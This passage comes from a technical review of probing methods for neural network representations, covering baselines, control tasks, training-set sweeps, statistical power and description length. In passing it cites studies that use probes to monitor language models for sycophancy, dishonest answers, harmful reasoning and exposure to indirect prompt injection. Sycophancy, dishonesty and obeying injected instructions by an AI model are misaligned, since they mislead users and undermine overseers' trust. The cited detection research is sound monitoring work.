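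Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments support the equivalence less well. Across all their probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this high agreement because it matches the correlation between the accuracy and log-loss versions of a single criterion, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. But those correlations are also low, so researchers who used different criteria, or who measured the same criterion with accuracy instead of log-loss, could easily have picked different probes.

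### Untrained encoders

A year before control tasks were introduced, Zhang and Bowman (2018) used the other kind of control, a random encoder, in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They compared recurrent networks trained on several tasks with networks that still had their random starting weights. Each probe was an MLP with 1,000 hidden units. They also scored a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data.

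| Share of probe training data | Most frequent tag | Untrained encoder, layer 1 | Best trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

With all the labeled data, the untrained encoder came within about three points of the best language model. With 1% of it, roughly 400 sentences, the untrained encoder trailed by 20 points and did worse than the simple rule. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input sentence, scored 93.1% with all the data, just below the untrained encoder, but 82.3% with 1% of the data, almost eight points above it.

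A recurrent network with random weights still preserves most of the information in a sentence. It gives each word its own random vector, and random vectors with hundreds of dimensions are almost never close together. At each step, the network mixes the current word's vector with its previous state, using the same random weights every time. The current word usually contributes most to the new state, and traces of earlier words fade with each step. Because the network transforms every sentence in the same way, a probe can learn to extract the information that remains. Engineers had long used this property in reservoir computing, where they leave a recurrent network random and train only the classifier on top.

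However, nothing makes a random network give similar words similar vectors. Its vectors for "cat" and "dog" are no closer than its vectors for "cat" and "the", so learning the tag of one word doesn't help the probe predict the tag of the other. The probe therefore has to learn tags word by word, which is harder with 400 training sentences than with 40,000, where most words appear many times. Traces of context lower accuracy further when data is scarce. With 1% of the data, probes scored about 79% on the untrained word vectors alone, compared with 74.5% after the first recurrent layer had mixed in the neighbouring words.

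Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training probes to identify, from one word's vector, the word a few positions away. The probes did better with untrained encoders than with any trained one. They infer that trained encoders' advantage in tagging doesn't come from storing more information about which words are nearby.

For some properties, an untrained network is a much easier baseline to beat. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements about animals, using the vectors of Llama-3.1-8B. All four scored an AUC of 1.0 on the trained model and between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy with random weights. Truth depends on how the words combine, so recognising individual words probably helps much less than it does in tagging. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched the vectors of three language models for interpretable features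 and found scores of 0.60 to 0.68 in random copies, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained models. It attributes the random copies' scores above 0.50 to similarities between the input vectors that remain after the random layers.

A single random network is also only one sample, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing a trained model with many random ones. One of its experiments used 100 copies that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights everywhere else. Keeping the word vectors separates what the later layers compute from what the vectors already contained, which a comparison with guessing can't do. In a test of spatial information, the trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, but by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. Even a small improvement can therefore be very unlikely to result from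 luck, so researchers need to report both its size and its reliability.

### Could neighbouring words explain the score?

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, argue that none of these controls can prove that a representation contains linguistic structure. They trained small MLPs to predict neighbouring words from a single BERT vector, with a vocabulary of 8,282. At the best layers, the probes predicted the next word correctly 62% of the time and the previous word 51%. Accuracy was still 24% for words two positions away. They therefore propose a "context-only hypothesis", that a probe learns its task purely from the identities of nearby words, and ask anyone who claims to have found syntax to rule it out.

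On their account, control tasks can't do so, because arbitrary labels test only how well a probe memorises. ELMo's or BERT's fixed word vectors can't either, because they leave out the context. An untrained encoder comes closer, since it does mix in neighbouring words, but a trained encoder might simply store the same context in a more convenient form. (Encoders trained on data where the property is useless are a stricter comparison.)

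Zhang and Bowman found that trained encoders tag better than untrained ones but record neighbouring words less exactly, which counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis. Kunz and Kuhlmann can reply that recovering the exact word is a conservative test, because a vector might record something just as useful, such as a similar word. But an encoder that records "some noun follows" instead of the particular noun has already done part of the grammatical analysis. Kunz and Kuhlmann see a continuum between useful features and explicit structure, and they conclude that probes can show only how easily a task can be learned from a representation, which is consistent with the data processing inequality.

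They also dispute the idea that restricting a probe exposes what the encoder has learned. If BERT's sixth layer encoded grammatical relations directly, its advantage over BERT's fixed word vectors should grow as labels become scarcer, but the fixed vectors did better when labels were scarce. They led with up to 1,024 examples when probes had to name the relation between two words, and layer 6 led only after that. When probes had to decide whether two words were linked at all, the fixed vectors led with up to 512 examples. An informal look at the errors suggested that probes quickly learned easy cases, such as the link between "the" and its noun, from vectors that made the word itself easy to recognise.

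One of Kunz and Kuhlmann's checks on ELMo shows how fragile such comparisons are. ELMo's word vectors have 512 dimensions and its first recurrent layer has 1,024. With the original vectors, the recurrent layer was ahead of the word vectors at every sample size. When they joined each word vector to a copy of itself, which adds no information, the word vectors moved ahead for samples of up to about 2,000 examples.

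### Test items that a probe can memorise

The choice of test items also affects these comparisons. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets used to probe for grammar and meaning. In the Penn Treebank tagging data, they counted 97.1% of the test items as solvable by recalling a label from the training data. They describe these items as words with a single label in training, but Zhang and Bowman's most-frequent-tag rule achieved only 89.9% on the same corpus, so the count probably includes words that occur with several tags.

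With those items removed, a linear probe scored 83.3% on BERT and 24.8% on a BERT with random weights. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that the familiar near-ties between trained and random encoders come largely from the datasets. In this task, however, their two encoders were far apart even before filtering, since the drops they report imply scores of about 97% for the trained BERT and 66% for the random one on the full test set. Filtering widened the gap from 31 points to 59, partly by design, because it leaves only about 1,600 items on which recalling a word's training label fails. BERT's 83% on those items is stronger evidence than the wider gap, because the probe can't have reached it by repeating those labels. The probe could still have used neighbouring words, so the result doesn't rule out the context-only hypothesis.

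The result doesn't hold for every task. On filtered Penn Treebank data, a linear probe that predicted whether two words were grammatically linked scored 64.5% on BERT and 63.1% on random BERT. An MLP scored 86.7% and 80.1%. A researcher who used only the linear probe would conclude that training had added almost nothing, but the MLP showed a gain of 6.6 percentage points.

### What shuffled labels can and can't rule out

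Many recent studies cite Hewitt and Liang but use a different control. They shuffle labels among individual examples, so the same word or sentence type no longer has a fixed label. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes control tasks in this looser way, as random labels assigned to inputs.

Shuffled labels leave any probe at chance on new examples, so selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. In *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026), the control stayed near chance throughout and selectivity tracked raw accuracy. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled three labels for 13 language models and got an average accuracy of 33.2%, compared with 69% to 91% for the real labels. Shuffling labels can expose mistakes like scoring a probe on its own training examples, but it can't show whether the probe relied on word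 identity, because it removes that shortcut too.

A probe that does a great deal of its own computation would still fail on random labels, so this failure doesn't show that a probe only reads out information. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) interprets it that way. To predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers, it used a probe that combines vectors from many positions in the model's reasoning. This probe reached 88.0%, against 31.9% for a linear one. It scored at chance after training on random labels, which the paper takes as a sign that it reads out information without doing extra computation. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) credits control tasks with catching 426 probes that fitted their training data and then failed on new examples. Ordinary held-out scoring already detects such probes, whereas Hewitt and Liang were concerned with memorisation that also improves scores on held-out data.

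Shuffling is more useful when a study reports only its best layer. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels had an average AUC of 0.488 across layers, but the highest AUC for a single layer was 0.622. A best-layer result should therefore be compared with 0.622 rather than the chance level of 0.5. The probes trained on the real labels exceeded 0.622, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.77.

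*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a vector taken from a model's written reasoning would restore the right answer when patched into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control gave each position a fixed random label, much as Hewitt and Liang had done with words. Another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they had learned more than position.

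For other properties, assigning each word a fixed label makes no sense as a control. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of character counting, points out that the number of letters in a word is already a fixed function of the word. It instead tests its probes on words that never occur in training.

Selectivity can also be negative while the real property is becoming easier to decode. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), selectivity for the length and depth of grammatical dependencies rose steadily during the training of two Pythia models but stayed below zero throughout. The control scores barely changed, so the rise in selectivity mostly reflected the rise in the real score.

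### Comparing the probe with the text alone

Researchers now often train a second classifier on the input text to measure how much the model's vectors add. They usually use logistic regression on TF-IDF features. TF-IDF represents a text by how often each word occurs in it, gives less weight to words that occur in many texts, and ignores most of the word order.

This control can make a result much smaller. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) probed a language model for ten emotions. Its best probe scored 63.6%, against 10.6% with shuffled labels, a gap of 53 points. But TF-IDF scored 54.6%, and a probe on the model's starting vectors scored 54.5%, which leaves only about nine points for the model's layers to contribute.

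The margin between probes and text-based classifiers varies a great deal between properties. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that TF-IDF came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of a probe for sycophantic answers in Gemma, and within 0.03 to 0.08 in Llama. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes on the models' vectors did better overall, but text alone did slightly better at recognising when a model was breaking a problem into parts, because models tend to use stock phrases for it. *Structured but Silent* (2026) made the text less helpful by writing 220 queries with misleading wording. On these queries, probes for the abilities a query demands got all three parts of the label right 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for three text-based classifiers.

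Some studies set rules for comparing probes with baselines. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes to beat TF-IDF by at least 10 points, and *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts only the margin over the strongest text-based or majority-class baseline. Any such margin depends on the number of labels, because the text classifier is also trained on them. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF detected toxic text with an AUC of 0.84 when trained on 500 labels and 0.90 when trained on about 5,000.

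If a probe beats TF-IDF, the property is easier to learn from the model's vectors than from word counts, but the information may still be in the text. The text classifier also needs all the text the model has processed. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that probes beat TF-IDF only modestly before a model reasoned and substantially afterwards. But its text classifier had only the prompt, while the vectors taken after reasoning also reflected what the model had written.

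In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed five language models for factors that affect blame, such as whether a person acted intentionally. In one of their two datasets, they tested the probes on types of scenario that were absent from training. The probes beat shuffled labels in all five models. They also generally beat probes trained on a random projection, which compresses each vector to 64 random mixtures of its components. A random projection preserves much of the vectors' geometry, so this comparison tests the effect of compression rather than setting a chance baseline. The probes beat TF-IDF across most layers in the three larger models, but Yu and colleagues don't report the same for the two smallest.

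A control score is an estimate, and its error can be large enough to change a conclusion. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) used probes to test whether language models had seen benchmark questions during training. Because a probe will use any difference in wording between the suspect questions and the comparison set, Braun corrected for how well surface features alone could separate them. When Braun repeated the correction with different random splits of the data, it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the chance distribution used for the test. Including that variation raised the p-value of the one apparently significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

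## Experiments that vary the classifier and the training-set size

Two encoders can swap ranks when the number of labelled examples changes, as SwAV and MSN did on ImageNet. To find out how often rankings change, researchers run sweeps, training many probes on the same vectors with different classifiers and training sets. Repeating the training and testing also shows whether a difference between two probes is large enough to trust.

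### Seven sentence encoders in 24 settings

Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, varied the classifier and the training-set size together. They needed to know how small a training set could be because they wanted to probe encoders in languages with few labelled sentences. SentEval, the standard toolkit at the time, supplied 100,000 training sentences per task. The usual argument for using so many was that large probes might otherwise miss information in the vectors, but Hewitt and Liang had warned that a powerful probe with enough examples can learn almost any task by itself.

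The study covered seven encoders, each of which turns a sentence into a single vector. Three combine existing word vectors without further training: a plain average, that average concatenated with each coordinate's minimum and maximum, and a recurrent network with random weights. The other four were the trained encoders InferSent, QuickThought, LASER and BERT. The study used nine English tasks. Some concerned surface properties of the sentence, such as its length or which of 1,000 words it contained. Others concerned grammar, such as whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, whether the subject was plural and whether the verb agreed with it.

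For each encoder and task, Eger and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier: logistic regression, an MLP, a random forest and naive Bayes. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees. Naive Bayes learns how each coordinate is distributed within each class, then combines the coordinates as if they were independent. The training sets had 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 or 100,000 sentences, which gave 24 combinations of classifier and training-set size. Every test set had 10,000 sentences.

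They measured the agreement between two settings, such as logistic regression with 10,000 sentences and naive Bayes with 2,000, as follows:

1. For one task, list the seven encoders' scores in the first setting.
2. List their scores in the second setting.
3. Correlate the two lists, and replace the correlation with zero if its p-value is above 0.2.
4. Repeat for the other tasks and average the nine results.

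When only the training-set size changed, agreement was fairly high. The average correlation between two sizes was 0.81 for logistic regression, 0.84 for the MLP, 0.85 for the random forest and 0.67 for naive Bayes. The worst pairs of sizes did much less well, at 0.50, 0.42, 0.62 and 0.29 respectively. Changing the classifier usually mattered more:

| Classifiers compared | Average over all pairs of sizes | Worst pair of sizes |
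|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and MLP | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression and random forest | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| MLP and random forest | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Random forest and naive Bayes | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| MLP and naive Bayes | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Logistic regression and naive Bayes | 0.20 | −0.06 |

A researcher using naive Bayes could therefore have ranked the encoders in an order unrelated to logistic regression's. The two classifiers agreed acceptably only when naive Bayes had 100,000 training sentences. Part of the disagreement probably reflects a poor choice of probe, since naive Bayes assumes that the coordinates of a vector are independent, and those of a neural network's vectors rarely are. Eger and colleagues also tuned the other three classifiers but not naive Bayes. But the random forest, which doesn't assume independence, agreed with logistic regression and the MLP at only about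 0.64.

### Which setting is the most stable?

Eger and colleagues then looked for the settings whose results were most typical. For each task, they found which of the 5,040 possible rankings of the seven encoders correlated best, on average, with the rankings from all 24 settings. They scored each setting by its correlation with this consensus ranking, counting only correlations of at least 0.75. They then added up the scores for the nine tasks, so the maximum was 9.

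Logistic regression with 10,000 sentences scored highest, at 7.6. Logistic regression with 20,000 scored 7.3, the random forest with 100,000 scored 7.2, and the MLP scored about 7.0 with 10,000 to 30,000. Naive Bayes was the least stable classifier. Across classifiers, the least stable training-set sizes were 2,000 and 100,000, even though 100,000 was SentEval's default.

These results depend on the settings included in the sweep. Logistic regression and the MLP account for 12 of the 24 settings and agree closely, so they pull the consensus towards their rankings. Sizes in the middle of the range also have an advantage, because they are closer to the other sizes than the extremes are. A sweep from 50,000 to a million sentences would probably have favoured a larger training set. Eger and colleagues warn against mistaking the stable region for a "region of truth". If most classifiers had the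 same weakness, it would also affect the consensus.

The study is also small in that each correlation compares only seven pairs of numbers, so Eger and colleagues chose a lenient significance cut-off of 0.2. Even then, a correlation must reach about 0.55 to count as more than zero, and it would need about 0.75 at the usual cut-off of 0.05. An average of 0.20 therefore mixes many zeros with some much larger values. Eger and colleagues add that the results may depend heavily on the choice of encoders. Their mixture of strong encoders and weak baselines probably made rankings easier to reproduce, because a change in the experiment is less likely to reverse the order of two encoders when the gap between them is large.

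The balance of labels can also matter. On four yes-or-no tasks, Eger and colleagues trained logistic regression on sets in which one class outnumbered the other by five or ten to one. For swapped words and subject–verb agreement, the encoders' scores still correlated with those from balanced sets at roughly 0.6 to 0.8. For plural subjects and passive voice, the correlation was typically zero.

Finally, they used logistic regression with about 10,000 examples to probe encoders in Turkish, Russian and Georgian. Many of the correlations with the English results were zero, and only the swapped-words task had positive correlations between every pair of languages. The encoders may really differ between languages, or the setting that was stable in English may not be stable elsewhere. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the full sweep covered only English.

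### How many test items does a comparison need?

Even with a fixed classifier and training set, a test set may be too small to show which of two probes is better. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured this using statistical power, the probability that a test will detect a real difference. Researchers usually aim for a power of at least 0.8.

Zhu and colleagues compared pairs of probes with McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one probe classifies correctly and the other doesn't. If the probes are equally good, each should be correct on about half of these items. To estimate power, they repeatedly drew samples of test items and counted how often the difference was significant, using probes trained from several random starting points. The table gives the smallest test set they tried that had enough power.

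| Comparison | Task | Difference in accuracy, in points | Test items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and a damaged copy of BERT | swapped words | 8.8 to 14.9 | 256 |
| BERT and GloVe | tense of the main verb | 0.9 to 4.9 | 4,096 |
| Logistic regression and MLP, both on BERT | sentence length | 2.5 to 4.9 | 3,072 |
| Logistic regression and MLP, both on BERT | swapped words | 0.7 to 2.2 | more than 16,384 |

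The damaged copy had gone through 200 extra training steps on scrambled text. GloVe gives each word one fixed vector, and the study averaged these over the sentence. BERT was better than GloVe at tense, but 1,024 test items were too few to show this reliably. Each test size was four times the previous one, so the number needed is between 1,024 and 4,096.

A short calculation shows where such numbers come from. Suppose that two probes differ in accuracy by Δ and that exactly one of them is right on a share *d* of the items. With *n* test items, one probe should win about *n*Δ more of these disagreements than the other. If the probes were equally good, random variation in that margin would have a standard deviation of about √(*nd*). A significant result at the usual 5% level requires a margin of 1.96 standard deviations. For a power of 0.8, the expected margin must be 0.84 standard deviations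 higher, or 2.8 in total. Solving *n*Δ = 2.8√(*nd*) gives:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × *d* / Δ².

If BERT and GloVe differ by 3.5 points and disagree in this way on 20% of items, the formula gives about 1,300 items, which is consistent with the simulations. Halving the difference would quadruple the number of items.

The formula also suggests that 16,384 items were enough to detect the small difference in the last row. If logistic regression and the MLP differed by 1.3 points and exactly one of them was right on 15% of items, about 7,000 test items should be enough. However, Zhu and colleagues report the average size of the difference regardless of its direction, so the MLP may have been ahead in some runs and behind in others. In that case, more test items wouldn't have settled which classifier was better. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the two perform effectively the same on this task.

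Many published test sets are small by these standards. Zhu and colleagues list test sets for part-of-speech tagging that range from 448 words in Marathi to 24,000 in Basque. If exactly one of two probes were right on 10% of the Marathi words, their accuracies would have to differ by more than 4 percentage points for a test to detect the difference with a power of 0.8. This matters for interpreting Pimentel and Cotterell's comparisons of encoders in Marathi.

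In the simulations, the training set was always four times the size of the test set. Probes with larger test sets therefore also had more training examples, so the simulations can't show how much of the increase in power came from each.

### An error in the recommended training-set sizes

Zhu and colleagues also propose a formula for the number of training examples, based on a standard result in learning theory. It applies to a family F that contains a finite number |F| of classifiers. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of the best classifier on *n* training examples falls short of the best in the family by no more than

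√(2 ln(2|F|/δ) / *n*).

They set δ to one in 100 million and require this shortfall to be at most half the difference Δ that a pilot study found between the two probes. The number of training examples is then

*n* = 8 ln(2|F|/δ) / Δ².

To use the formula, Zhu and colleagues had to count the classifiers in F. For a vector with D dimensions, a logistic regression has D + 1 parameters, including the offset. A computer stores each as a 32-bit number, which can take 2³² values. They multiplied the two figures to get |F| = 2³² × (D + 1). But each parameter can take any of its values independently of the others, so the correct count is 2³² raised to the power D + 1, or 2^(32(D+1)). Similarly, a lock with three dials of ten digits has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations, not 10 × 3 = 30.

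BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so the correct count is 2 to the power of 24,608. The logarithm in the formula rises from about 48 to about 17,076, and every recommended training-set size for logistic regression on BERT grows by a factor of about 356. For BERT and its damaged copy, the correction raises one pilot study's recommendation from 22,263 training examples to about 7.9 million.

In the simulations, roughly 1,000 training examples and 256 test items were enough for that comparison, so even the uncorrected recommendation was more than 20 times too high. The bound has to hold for any data and for every classifier in the family, which makes it far too conservative for a particular comparison. It is also unstable. For BERT and GloVe, pilot studies of different sizes led to recommendations between 158,315 and 4.6 million, before any correction. The recommended sizes always had enough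 power, which Zhu and colleagues take as support for their method, but almost any very large size would have had enough. The power simulations don't use the bound, so the error doesn't affect them, and they are the useful evidence from this study.

### Variation between training runs

An MLP starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different probes. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, measured this variation to help motivate a method that doesn't train a classifier. For each of five encoders, they trained 21 classifiers to predict a preposition's meaning in context from its vector. They trained each classifier ten times on 4,282 examples and tested it on 457.

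With logistic regression, the gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 0.22 to 0.66 percentage points, or one to three test items. The starting point should make little difference here because the fitting problem is convex. The gap was 1.1 to 3.5 points for networks with one hidden layer and 1.5 to 7.9 points for those with two. The 7.9-point gap occurred on BERT-large, where accuracy ranged from 64.3% to 72.2%.

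These differences are large enough to change which encoder looks better. The next table gives the lowest and highest accuracies over ten runs for BERT-base and RoBERTa-large, a larger model from 2019 with a similar design.

| Probe | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75.9 to 76.6 | 77.5 to 77.9 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 32 units | 75.3 to 78.6 | 74.8 to 78.3 |
| MLP, hidden layers of 256 and 64 units | 75.5 to 78.8 | 73.7 to 75.7 |

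RoBERTa-large scores higher than BERT-base in every run with logistic regression, and BERT-base scores higher in almost every run with the larger MLP. With the small MLP, a researcher who trained each probe once could have found either model ahead. The test set adds uncertainty, because an accuracy of about 77% on 457 items has a standard error of two percentage points. Repeating the training wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, because all ten runs use the same test items.

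### Scarce, imbalanced and mislabelled data

The sweeps described so far used encoders from 2019 or earlier. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison on Gemma-2-9B, a language model from 2024. Their 113 yes-or-no datasets included whether a headline had appeared on a front page and whether one sentence followed logically from another. They tested five standard probes:

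- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the directions along which the vectors vary most
- nearest neighbour
- XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier mistakes
- an MLP

Each probe was tested with ten settings. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, logistic regression had the highest AUC on more datasets than any other probe.

Kantamneni and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could improve on these probes. An SAE rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set, and they hoped a probe would learn more easily from those features. For each dataset, they selected the probe with the best validation score, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the candidates improved the result. In the experiments with scarce or imbalanced data, they report the score of the selected probe,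 so those results don't show how the five standard probes compare.

The experiments used training sets as small as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any size or ratio. With very few examples, most methods had perfect validation scores, so validation couldn't identify the best one. A researcher with only a few labels therefore has to choose a probe on other grounds, such as its performance on similar tasks.

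To test the effect of mislabelled data, Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the training labels at random. This also corrupted the validation labels, so they compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe instead of selecting the best candidate. Logistic regression did better on average.

Real labelling errors gave a different result. The CoLA dataset labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 of its sentences and disagreed with 25% of the labels. Three probes trained on the original labels (logistic regression, a probe on 128 SAE features and a probe on a single SAE feature) were about equally accurate when scored against the models' votes. But on the sentences where the votes contradicted the original labels, the single-feature probe did best and logistic regression did worst, probably because a probe with one feature has less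 capacity to learn the annotators' mistakes. Randomly flipped labels don't test for this because they contain no pattern for a probe to learn.

Class imbalance can help if it comes from extra data. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied cases where positive examples are rare but negatives are plentiful. They trained probes to detect spam with Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers with Llama-3.3-70B. For each number of positive examples, they compared a balanced training set with one that used all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

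With one to ten positive examples, the extra negatives raised the AUC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. The imbalanced sets were also much larger, so the comparison measures the effect of adding negatives, not of imbalance alone. The benefit didn't clearly carry over when Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails: the extra negatives raised AUC by 0.012 with few positives and lowered it by 0.011 with many.

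Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more spam examples. For the five best probes, doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. With 10 or 20 times as many spam examples, SAE probes kept improving, but probes that compared each vector with the two class averages became much worse. They suggest that many similar synthetic messages shift the spam average away from that of real spam.

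### When the number of examples changes the ranking of models

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained probes on six language models to predict when an agent should call a tool. The full training set had 900 examples, and the study repeated the training with smaller shares of it. The AUCs for the three best models were:

| Training examples | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B |
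|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.894 | 0.887 | 0.882 |
| 225 | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.929 |
| 450 | 0.936 | 0.942 | 0.937 |
| 900 | 0.948 | 0.952 | 0.957 |

The order of the three models at 900 examples is the reverse of their order at 90. The smallest model has the shortest vectors, which may have helped when labels were scarce, since a linear probe then has fewer weights to learn. But the three models are never more than 0.012 apart, so the reversal could partly be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the change in Llama-3.3-70B, which trailed Qwen3-4B by 0.068 with 90 examples and by only 0.012 with 900. A study with the smaller training set would have greatly overstated the gap between them.

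### Linear probes and MLPs on recent models

In several sweeps from 2026, replacing a linear probe with an MLP made almost no difference. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compared logistic regression with a 256-unit MLP for detecting hallucinations, using three language models and three datasets. The two probes' scores never differed by more than 0.002 in any of the nine combinations, and both averaged 0.952. The study used the best layer in each case, where the property may already be easy for a linear probe to read out.

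The advantage of an MLP probe over a linear one can depend on the layer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained both kinds of probe to track the state of a task as a model processes its input. At the layers the study focuses on, a two-layer MLP was at most 0.75 percentage points more accurate than a linear probe. At the first layer of a Mamba model (a recurrent alternative to the transformer) on a bracket-matching task, the MLP was about 6 points more accurate. The study suggests that the early layer encodes the information in a partly non-linear form and that later layers make it linear. A researcher who used only a linear probe would therefore see accuracy rise more from the early layer to the later ones than a researcher who used an MLP.

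MLPs can also do worse than linear probes. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained probes to detect whether an agent had read text containing hidden instructions from an attacker. On held-out data, using vectors from single layers, linear probes had AUCs of 0.948 to 0.972, ordinary MLPs had 0.892 to 0.947, and MLPs with shortcut connections between layers had 0.810 to 0.955.

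The study concludes that extra non-linear capacity does not help here. This is true for its setup, but a sufficiently large MLP can approximate any linear probe, so the MLP's lower score must come from too few examples or imperfect optimisation. All the probes used the same learning rate and ten passes through the training data, and these settings may have suited the linear probes better.

Scores can also change with little effect on the ranking of models. *GENEB* (2026) tested 11 models of DNA sequences on 13 tasks, with linear probes and MLPs. The MLPs scored slightly higher on average, but the top five models stayed in the same order. Over all 143 combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.964. That figure partly reflects the tasks, because an easy task tends to produce high scores with either probe. The rank correlation between the models'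 average scores is more informative. It was 0.973, equivalent to about three swaps between neighbours in the ranking.

*GENEB* reports closer agreement between classifiers than Eger and colleagues, who found an average correlation of 0.79 between logistic regression and MLPs. But Eger and colleagues computed a correlation for each task separately and included pairs with different training-set sizes. *GENEB* averaged scores over 13 tasks before computing the correlation, which removes much of the variation that can reorder models on a single task. Rankings based on many tasks are therefore likely to be more robust than claims about one property.

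### Which tokens the probe reads

A researcher who probes a long text must also decide how to combine the vectors of its tokens, and this choice can matter far more than the choice between a linear probe and an MLP. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained MLP probes to predict from a model's written reasoning whether its final answer would be harmful. They tested seven reasoning models with four kinds of training data. Probes on the last token had an average AUC of 0.720. Average pooling, which takes the mean over all tokens, raised this to 0.913, and max pooling, which keeps the highest value in each dimension, raised it to 0.925. The last token did worse than either kind of pooling in all 28 combinations of model and training data.

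The choice of pooling also changed the order of the models. With one kind of training data, Qwen3-4B had the lowest AUC of the seven models on the last token (0.530) but the highest with max pooling (0.966). Gemma-4-12B went from the highest on the last token (0.856) to the second lowest with max pooling (0.862). A researcher who used only the last token would have concluded that Qwen3-4B's reasoning contained almost no usable sign of a harmful answer.

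Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooling could also create a misleading advantage. When SAE probes and standard probes both used only the last token, the SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Max pooling for the SAE probes alone raised this share to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the standard probes also combined all the tokens, using learned weights, so more than half of the SAE probes' apparent wins had depended on limiting the standard probes to one token.

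## Learning curves and description length as probe scores

A probe's accuracy after training on 10,000 examples is one point on its learning curve, which plots performance against the number of training examples. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed description length, a score that depends on the whole curve. It is the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the representations, and it is low if the final probe predicts well and needs few examples to reach that performance. Zhang and Bowman had separated trained encoders from untrained ones by cutting the training data, and Hewitt and Liang had separated real labels from arbitrary ones by shrinking the probe. Voita and Titov wanted a score that would show both differences without a search for the right training-set size or probe size.

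### The online code

Suppose Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability *p*, an efficient code can send that label in −log₂ *p* bits. This is 1 bit if *p* is 1/2 and 3 bits if it is 1/8. The total over all labels is the probe's log loss, so the better the probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits Alice has to send. But Bob doesn't have the probe, and sending its weights would take many more bits.

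The online code solves this by having Bob train an identical probe:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the type of probe, the training procedure and the random seed. They divide the *n* labels into blocks that end at positions *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*_S = *n*.
2. Alice sends the first *t*₁ labels at log₂ *K* bits each, where *K* is the number of possible labels.
3. Alice and Bob each train a probe on all the labels sent so far. Their data and seed match, so their probes do too.
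4. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block, which costs the probe's total log loss on that block.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has every label.

The description length is therefore

L = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels *t*ᵢ + 1 to *t*ᵢ₊₁), summed over *i* = 1, …, S − 1,

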